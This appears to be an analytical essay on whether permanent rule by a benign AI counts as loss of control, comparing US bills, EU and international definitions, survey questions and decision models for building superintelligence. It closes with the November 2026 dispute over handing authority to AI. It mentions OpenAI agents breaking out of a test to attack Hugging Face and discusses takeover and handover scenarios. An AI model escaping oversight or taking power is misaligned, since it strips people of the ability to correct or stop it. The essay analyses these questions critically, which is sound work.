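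The senators' bill also counts "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets" as an adverse AI incident, even if no one dies and no system misbehaves. That describes much of gradual disempowerment. PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a page that tracks the bill, showed it still in committee in June 2026.

The proposal closest to the control definition is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it would ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". Disempowerment without destruction would therefore be enough. As with human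 dominance, the test is what a system could do, whatever it intends. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* adds that the definition also covers systems able to threaten or displace the federal government.

The ban is wider than the control definition in one respect. It would outlaw a machine that could disempower humanity if ordered to, even if the machine were perfectly obedient and people still controlled it. Sanders and Casar can defend this on practical grounds, because it may be impossible to tell in advance whether such a machine will stay obedient. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House and Senate versions both went to committee and neither has become law.

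Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to stop or shut down their most powerful systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). This central rule does not define catastrophe, and it would apply however well a system behaved. In the terms of the eight-button panel, it protects secure control, which is the control people would keep if the system stopped cooperating.

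These differences affect whether a law would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. California's loss-of-control clause makes such an attack reportable only if it kills or injures somebody. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the loss of control alone would probably be enough. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and a colleague introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, might not have applied. It covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems offered to customers, but this attack began inside a test with a model that OpenAI had not released.

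None of these bills is likely to pass unchanged. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, by 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also reports that Lori Trahan, a Democratic author of the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it to expand incident reporting and leave stricter state laws in place. President Trump still opposes rules that might slow the industry. In September he and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a safety accord, which is voluntary, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026).

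### Official definitions that do not mention harm

Companies can follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code names loss of control as a systemic risk, which companies must assess and reduce. It defines this risk as "risks from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify ..." (quoted in Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, *The Loss of Control Playbook*, 2025).

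This leaves out how people fare afterwards. Losing any one of the three abilities is enough, which settles a case that was hard to classify using the numerical measures of control. A ruler that grants every request can be directed, but if nobody can shut it down, it falls under the Code, as does a ruler that ignores requests.

A systemic risk must also have a "significant impact on the Union market". Stix and colleagues take this to exclude small failures, and they read the impact as a negative one. If they are right, the general requirement includes harm even though the specific one does not. But the phrase literally covers any large impact, and a machine that governed Europe would have one even if nobody became poorer.

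The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a large international group of experts, uses a more demanding test. As Stix and colleagues quote it, control is lost when AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Permanent benign domination meets both conditions. The second resembles the recovery condition in the amended definition, although "no clear path" is vaguer than a 50 per cent chance within a lifetime. The test excludes a patient machine that would hand back power on request. It also excludes an AI agent that deletes a company's database against instructions, because its owners can turn it off. Stix and colleagues point out that the European Code, read literally, would include the deleted database.

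Other official and expert statements do make harm part of losing control. A 2025 statement from scientists meeting in Shanghai has nearly the same wording as the international report but adds "posing catastrophic and existential risks". RAND writes of "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". Under these wordings, someone who believed an AI ruler was reliably kind could say that it posed no such risks and had no such consequences, and would then have to conclude that nobody had lost control.

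These definitions differ most clearly when applied to three kinds of ruler. The three include a dictator with an obedient AI army because the control definition did not count that case before it was amended.

| | Kind AI that seizes power | Kind AI that people appoint and cannot remove | Dictator with an obedient AI army |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California and New York** | Only if it takes property or hurts people on the way | No | Not if people supervise the killing, unless the AI helps make a weapon of mass destruction |
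| **European Code** | Yes | Yes, because nobody can shut it down | Not as loss of control |
| **International AI Safety Report, 2025** | Yes | Yes | No, because somebody controls the army |
| **Hawley and Blumenthal's bill** | Yes | Not while it follows its instructions | Not as loss of control, but as an erosion of civil liberties |
| **Sanders and Casar's bill** | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the AI could disempower humanity |

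The last column is a problem for every source except Sanders and Casar. State lawmakers described machines that act without supervision, and the scientists described machines that nobody controls. A tyrant who closely supervises his machines fits neither description, although he could leave people worse off than any benevolent machine would.

### A scale that runs from inconvenience to extinction

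Stix and colleagues, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted a definition that officials could act on. They feared that without one, people would raise false alarms over minor failures and miss early signs of serious ones. They grade loss of control by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing, whether or not the damage already done can be reversed.

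They read 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. Four of these ended in human extinction, and the other eight involved such things as pandemics, blackouts, war and economic disruption. From the results they derived three grades:

- **Deviation** covers harm that is small and easy to contain. Stix and colleagues do not regard it as true loss of control.
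- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** covers events that are as severe as possible and permanent, "such as events that result in humanity as a whole becoming extinct".

The border between the lower two grades is about 1.4 billion dollars, an American threshold for a national emergency adjusted for inflation. The top of the scale is 550 trillion dollars, the cost they assign to extinction. They convert dollars to a score from 0 to 100 with the formula

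score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

so that every tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. The national threshold scores 62, the cheapest of the 12 scenarios, at 30 billion dollars, scores 71, and extinction scores 100.

This scale does not cover benign domination. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature", and they consider only scenarios with bad outcomes. If one applied their formula anyway, a takeover that permanently disempowered humanity but cost the world only one dollar would score 0. That would make it a Deviation, the same grade as a real case they mention in which a shopping agent bought something without asking its user.

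This happens because Stix and colleagues measure harm in money, which they chose because officials already use it and because longer and wider disasters usually cost more. They also use the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, which they consider close enough for the scenarios they plotted. Every scenario therefore lies on one diagonal line, and the graph cannot show an event that lasts forever and hurts nobody. They suggest that later researchers might measure health or wellbeing instead, but a regime that kept people healthy and happy would score 0 on those too. A scale of lost control would put the same event at the top. On the eight-button panel, for example, secure control falls from 3 bits to 0.

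Extinction also dominates the highest grade because the graph includes only scenarios that someone could put a price on, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction is unusually easy to price. They describe the border more broadly than their examples suggest, as the point at which humanity "loses control over its future in an absolute sense". Permanent rule by a kind ruler would also meet that description.

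Such a ruler fits better into their later argument. They define a "state of vulnerability" as one in which AI systems have, or could get, enough resources, permissions and ability to cause loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be a bad goal or a malfunction, and they expect malfunctions to remain possible even if researchers learn to give machines the right goals. People living under a benign machine they could not overrule would always be in this state. The control definition calls this state the catastrophe, but Stix and colleagues treat it as the condition that makes one possible. They think society will probably reach it, and that people would then have to prevent any trigger indefinitely.

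### Extinction and disempowerment as separate probabilities

Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, treat permanent disempowerment as a separate category from human extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation. They allow that it could happen despite "continued biological survival and material prosperity". Disempowerment also has its own chain of causes, which begins when people transfer important decisions to AI. No stage requires a disaster, so evidence that people would survive one does not make disempowerment less likely.

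They do not estimate the probability of any of the three, but distinguishing between them affects other people's estimates. Redwood Research's rough figures imply that about a quarter of hostile AI takeovers would end in extinction. On those figures, someone who gives such a takeover an 8 per cent chance should answer 2 per cent when asked about extinction and 8 per cent when asked about losing power.

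### What survey questions ask

AI Impacts has asked researchers about extinction and disempowerment together several times. In its 2022 survey, which 738 people answered, it asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the question in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and the median was again 5 per cent.

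Someone who expects extinction and someone who expects a comfortable life under machines could both have answered 5. The word "similarly" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the disempowerment must be as lasting as extinction, or as bad. Researchers who think a kind ruler would be good for people would include benign domination on the first reading but not on the second.

The answers are sensitive to the wording of the question. Some respondents were asked instead about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Their median answer was 10 per cent in both 2022 and 2023, higher than for the general question, although one way for AI to cause those outcomes cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered the two versions, so individuals were not necessarily inconsistent, but mentioning control seems to have made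 the danger easier to imagine.

The researchers also divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The survey gave rapid growth in human flourishing as its example of the good end and human extinction as its example of the bad end. A respondent could consistently have put a kind ruler at the good end and then counted it as disempowerment a few questions later.

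The Forecasting Research Institute used a much narrower definition in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024), a study in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics discussed the subject for weeks. The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that left the human population tiny or extremely poor for at least a million years. The median estimate of the chance of this by 2100 was 20 per cent among the worried and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. No form of benign domination would count, since its subjects are neither few nor poor. The sceptics' low figure therefore does not show whether they expected humans to stay in charge, and the study treated the displacement of humans by AI as a separate matter.

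Pollsters have come closer to asking the public whether they would accept rule by AI, but have asked only about giving AI a small share of power. In 2021 the Spanish university IE asked Europeans whether they would reduce the number of members of parliament and give the seats to an AI, and 51 per cent were in favour. This is some evidence that many people do not find AI in government repellent, but poor evidence that they would accept benign domination, because voters who disliked the AI's decisions could elect a parliament that took its seats away.

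## How the answer changes the decision to build superintelligent AI

Two governments could agree on every forecast about superintelligence and still disagree about whether to build it, because one rates life under a benign AI ruler much more highly than the other does.

### A worked decision

Give lasting human control a value of 1 and destruction a value of 0, and call the value of benign domination v. Suppose that building a superintelligence leads to destruction with a probability of 0.1, to benign domination with a probability of 0.7 and to lasting human control with a probability of 0.2. Suppose also that not building it is worth 0.6, which is less than 1 because people might ruin their future without any help from AI. The value of building is then

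(0.1 × 0) + (0.7 × v) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.2 + 0.7v

Building is the better choice if its value is more than 0.6, which happens when v is above about 0.57. A government that puts v at 0.8 values building at 0.76 and goes ahead, while one that puts v at 0.3 values it at 0.41 and refuses.

Counting benign domination as a catastrophe raises the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 80 per cent without changing what anyone expects to happen. The label does not affect the decision of a government that multiplies values by probabilities, once it has chosen v. It matters a great deal to a government that rejects any project with more than, say, a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. This rule is easy to apply but can lead to bad decisions. If v is 0.7 and benign domination counts as a catastrophe, the rule forbids a project worth 0.69. If v is 0.3 and benign domination does not count, the rule permits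 a project worth less than doing nothing.

All these numbers are illustrative, and changing one can change the decision. The table keeps the three probabilities fixed and varies the value of not building.

| Value of not building | Building wins if v is above |
|---|---|
| **0.2** | 0 |
| **0.4** | 0.29 |
| **0.6** | 0.57 |
| **0.8** | 0.86 |
| **0.9** | 1 |

Someone who expects humanity to wreck its own future should build superintelligent AI even if life under its control would be barely better than extinction. If they instead expect humanity to do very well, they should refuse to build it unless they think it would run the future better than people ever could.

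### When the odds stop mattering

Luck compares the decision to boarding an aeroplane. Passengers know that the plane might crash, but they board because it will probably land safely. If the best they could hope for were a hijacking in which everyone got off unharmed after a traumatic few days, they could see that boarding was a bad idea without knowing the odds.

If the best a superintelligence could offer people is the life of a pet, the decision to build one depends heavily on whether that life is good. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said in 2015 that people want to be "the family pet", so he would still need to know how likely the bad outcomes were before deciding. Sparrow thinks that a pet has no freedom and that such a life is bad for people, so he can oppose building a superintelligence without knowing those odds.

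The worked example is more optimistic than the hijacked plane case because it includes a 20 per cent chance of human control. Without that chance, building would be worth at most v, so anyone who put v below 0.6 could not justify it at any odds.

In a footnote, Luck adds the condition that the other options are not worse. People might board the hijacked plane to escape an erupting volcano. Suppose that not building is worth only 0.3, that v is 0.5 and that human control is impossible. Building is then the better choice if the chance of benign domination is above 60 per cent, so the odds matter again. To dismiss the odds, Sparrow needs a claim about life without superintelligence as well as about life under it.

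### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that not building superintelligence would be unsafe. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. Some critics compare building one to Russian roulette, but he prefers to compare it to a risky operation for severe heart disease. The patient may die during the operation, but will die before long without it.

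He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. With a superintelligence, their yearly risk of death might stay at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, building raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent.

Bostrom's calculation has only two outcomes, immediate death and success, so a kind ruler counts as a success if people live long lives under it. Loss of freedom can affect the result only through the weights he gives to the quality of a year before and after the launch. Suppose the launch has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise always produces a kind ruler. By his formula, building is still better if a year under the ruler is worth more than about 3 per cent of a year now. The threshold is this low because people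 would live so much longer under the ruler. If the ruler's medicine raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold would be about 74 per cent.

Someone could fairly object to treating freedom as part of the quality of each year, because a longer life cannot make up for losing it. A person who would not accept slavery for 40 years may not accept it for 1,400 either. Bostrom does consider people who value extra years less as life gets longer, since few would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. This makes his model somewhat more cautious, but it still counts only length and quality of life. A reader of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the version of the paper on the forum LessWrong, objected that people also want things such as living in a world they understand. The reply agreed that people have such preferences, but defended studying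 one part of ethics at a time.

Bostrom also counts only people who are alive now, and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. This matters a great deal for benign domination, because most of the people who lived under a permanent ruler would be born after its launch. He says that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy, but critics have read it as a call for speed. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, takes Bostrom to be mostly in favour of rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

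Bostrom often recommends a delay. Unless the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow, his simpler models favour waiting a few years at most. A more detailed version favours a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers move quickly until they have a system that is ready to launch, then pause for some months or a few years, because researchers can learn much more from the real system than from its weaker predecessors.

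In his models, people use the delay to make the system less likely to kill them. They could also use it to decide what they think of benign domination. Suppose v is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.9, and the other numbers are the same as in the original example. Building now is worth 0.34 if v is 0.2 and 0.83 if v is 0.9, which averages 0.585, slightly less than the 0.6 for never building. If people wait until they know v, they will build only if it is 0.9. Waiting is then worth the average of 0.83 and 0.6, which is 0.715, minus whatever is lost through the delay. Waiting is the best choice if that loss is less than 0.115. But nobody can learn v by trying out a ruler that cannot be removed. People would have to learn it from argument and from living with weaker systems that they can still switch off.

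### The dangers of staying in charge

If humanity refuses a kind ruler, it remains exposed to its own wars and errors. Bostrom expects the danger from other powerful technologies to grow, and thinks an aligned superintelligence could help people avoid war and counter new biological weapons. Baum cites an estimate that implies a 2 to 18 per cent chance of at least one nuclear war during a 20-year delay. The upper figure is higher than the chance of destruction in the worked example.

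The two figures measure different losses, however. Most nuclear wars would leave survivors who could rebuild, whereas the 10 per cent in the example is the chance of total destruction. The example also already accounts for human error by valuing a future without superintelligence at 0.6 instead of 1. Anyone who thinks this objection is decisive is arguing for a lower value. At 0.3, building superintelligence would be the better choice whenever v was above about 0.14.

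Opponents of AI rule can also reply that people do not need a ruler to get this protection. An obedient system could forecast the effects of a decision, help governments negotiate and design vaccines. A ruler would add protection only when people would ignore good advice, for example when a government has decided to start a war. Such situations are the strongest argument for a limited guardian such as Goertzel's AI nanny, but a machine that prevents wars does not have to decide everything else. A ruler would also make its own mistakes, and nobody could correct them.

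This reply gives little comfort to people who are dying now. Bostrom points out that old, sick or poor people have less to lose from an early launch than the young and healthy, and less time to wait for a safer one. A 25-year-old may prefer to wait 30 years for a machine that people can control, but an 80-year-old would then lose any chance of benefiting from it. Launching now for the 80-year-old's sake would leave the 25-year-old under a ruler for the rest of a life that could be very long.

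### What each view recommends

The worked example also indicates where effort does the most good. Moving 0.1 of probability from destruction to benign domination adds 0.1 × v to the value of building, and moving 0.1 from benign domination to human control adds 0.1 × (1 − v). If v is 0.9, preventing destruction adds 0.09 and preserving human control adds only 0.01. If v is 0.2, the figures are 0.02 and 0.08. People who think well of benign domination therefore have most reason to work on making a ruling AI kind, while those who think badly of it have most reason to keep AI correctable or to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

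Sparrow argues that a concern for freedom gives people strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. He calls work on friendly AI "a distraction" because even if it succeeded, people would still have a master. A common objection is that a halt is pointless because people will invent whatever they can. Sparrow replies that anyone who believes this should worry just as much about genetically modified super-intelligent tapirs, which look no harder to create. He has a point about inevitability, but companies are spending billions of dollars on AI and not on tapirs. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord says that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty on it between the United States and China are both possible.

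A halt could also go wrong. Bostrom's list of dangers includes secret programmes, an exemption that moves the work into the military, and a short pause that becomes permanent. He also fears that enforcing a pause would require a strong system of control and push the world towards totalitarianism. An authority able to inspect every computer on Earth might take major decisions away from most people, which is what a halt is supposed to prevent.

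The best-known call for a halt is the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the risks of AI, released it on 22 October 2025 and later counted almost 65,000 signatures. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that "it will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Russell, who signed the statement, says it is simply a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense.

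The word "controllably" means that the prohibition would still apply to a kind machine that nobody could stop, even if it were safe. Public support alone would not lift the prohibition either, because the signatories require both conditions. The wording leaves a gap, since "it" strictly refers to the development of superintelligence, and a company could keep careful control of a project whose finished product then ruled everybody. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, closes this gap by describing a prohibition until the technology itself is "reliably safe and controllable". The statement's preamble also lists disempowerment and losses of freedom, dignity and control as concerns, alongside extinction.

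The signatories object to different things. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio asks for systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", a condition that a kind AI ruler might meet. The actor Stephen Fry objects to a power that people could "neither understand nor control", which would rule out even a kind ruler. Wozniak also signed, ten years after his remark about the family pet. He may have changed his mind, or he may only want proof that the AI would be safe.

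The institute released the statement with a poll of Americans, in which 64 per cent said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Because the question combined safety and control, the poll does not show how many people would accept a superintelligence that was safe but could not be controlled.

Some people work on making a ruling AI kind even though they do not want to be ruled. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule everyone permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence, and he was more afraid that everyone would die. In the terms of the example, he excludes both human control and not building, which leaves only destruction and benign domination. Any v above 0 is then a reason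 to make the ruler kind. His conclusion follows from his premises, but it depends on the claim that nobody can stop superintelligence, which Ord and the signatories reject.

Another policy is to build very capable systems that people can still correct, retrain and switch off. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz discusses computer scientist Boaz Barak's version, in which people use AI systems to monitor other AI systems and keep the trustworthy ones ahead of the rest. By Mowshowitz's account, Barak thinks this will fail on the present path because it requires limiting the speed of progress, which nobody knows how to do. *Keep The Future Human* argues that people will certainly be unable to control a superintelligence. If that is right, correctable AI is a realistic aim only for systems well below that level.

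A planned handover differs from the Teslo employee's position because people would choose it while they still had alternatives. Carlsmith allows that a handover might be right one day, after people have had time to understand the choice. Someone who puts v close to 1 has little reason to wait that long, except to make sure that the machine is kind. Mowshowitz opposes a handover, but the only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI. He thinks that most AI companies know people do not want a handover, but that the companies have no better plan and hope somebody will think of one in time.

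### The dispute of November 2026

In an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, urged the audience to reject what he called the "silent consensus" in the AI industry. This is the belief that machines will take over from people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry share this belief because the takeover seems inevitable to them, not because they agree that it is good. OpenAI published the lecture as an essay on 18 November, with a note that the views were Ball's own.

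A week later, Mills (2026) reported on a similar argument inside Anthropic in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by the news site Axios. According to people familiar with discussions at the company, some employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. In Mills's account of the reasoning, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, just as it would make sense for people to drive much less once cars drove themselves more safely.

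Mills connected this view with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei said in February that where lives and safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to humans. Mills also reported him saying that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often called publicly for human control of AI, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

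Amodei replied the same day on X. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints the post. He wrote that "it's absurd to suggest" he believes people should "surrender human free will" to AI. Advocates of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but says that even if it were true, people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He thinks the same argument applies "word for word against governance by AI". This is close to Sparrow's view of the benevolent dictator, since the objection holds even if the machine governs well.

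He then accused the article of confusing AI governing society with AI completing a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He strongly opposes AI government, but his view of automating tasks is "mixed". He says automation will save many lives but may need limits where it would eliminate too many jobs too quickly, where people cannot trust an AI's work on safety, or where AI builds the next generation of AI without meaningful human supervision. He added that people may simply prefer to do some things themselves.

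Amodei also argued that other companies sell much the same products as Anthropic. He accused some chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", meaning that they repeat slogans about human control without doing anything differently. Axios stood by its report, and a spokesperson told Newsweek that it "speaks for itself" and had covered Anthropic's response at length (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

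Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Altman also called a cure for cancer in exchange for all agency and control "a terrible sales pitch". Bostrom's calculation of life expectancy would favour that exchange. Elon Musk repeated his old prediction that people will be "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives, although he also supports linking brains to computers so that people can keep up.

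The report and the denial can both be accurate, because Mills attributed the wish for a handover to some employees, whereas Amodei was describing his own opinion. Mowshowitz finds that the denial matches Amodei's earlier public statements. The closest thing he found to contrary evidence was a slide in an Anthropic presentation, which he dates to 2023, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". He doubts that the company fully approved the slide and says that Amodei did not present it. However, Amodei's post did not address his remark about life-critical decisions or his prediction about AI leading research. His distinction could cover both if he regards them as tasks.

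How much the distinction protects people depends on where tasks end and government begins. Driving is clearly a task, because the passenger of a self-driving car chooses the destination, everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, and a city that dislikes the results can take the cars off the road. No agreed measure of success could prove that a machine governs better, because much of politics is a dispute about what to aim for. An idea from Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, as Mills describes it, falls between the two. AI systems might distribute a society's economic resources according to what they judge they should reward in people, perhaps using principles derived from human values. Whoever distributes resources for a whole society has much of the power of a government, even if the work can be described as a task.

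Many small tasks can also add up to government, as in gradual disempowerment. It is more useful to ask whether people could take a task back without the machine's cooperation than to ask how big the task is. Amodei's example of AI building AI supports this. He lists writing software as an ordinary task, but says that letting AI do it too independently could make AI improve faster than people can control. The Straits Times reports that, according to Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September and each version speeds up work on the next.

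On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would raise the limits as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their reason: even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The proposal is closer to the control definition than most company policies are, because it would limit an AI's power relative to humanity's even if the AI is benign.

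The details are less convincing. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model could become able to overrule people without crossing a threshold, because predicting text and winning a conflict with people are different abilities. OpenAI would also use other tests, and wants companies to prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold.

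OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. In the worked example, this means setting v below 0.6. Amodei's statements about AI government suggest a low v too. Someone who puts v at 0.3 and the chance of destruction at 10 per cent should build only if the chance of lasting human control is above about 47 per cent, more than twice the figure in the example. They might also build if they thought a less careful rival would build anyway, because not building would then no longer be worth 0.6.
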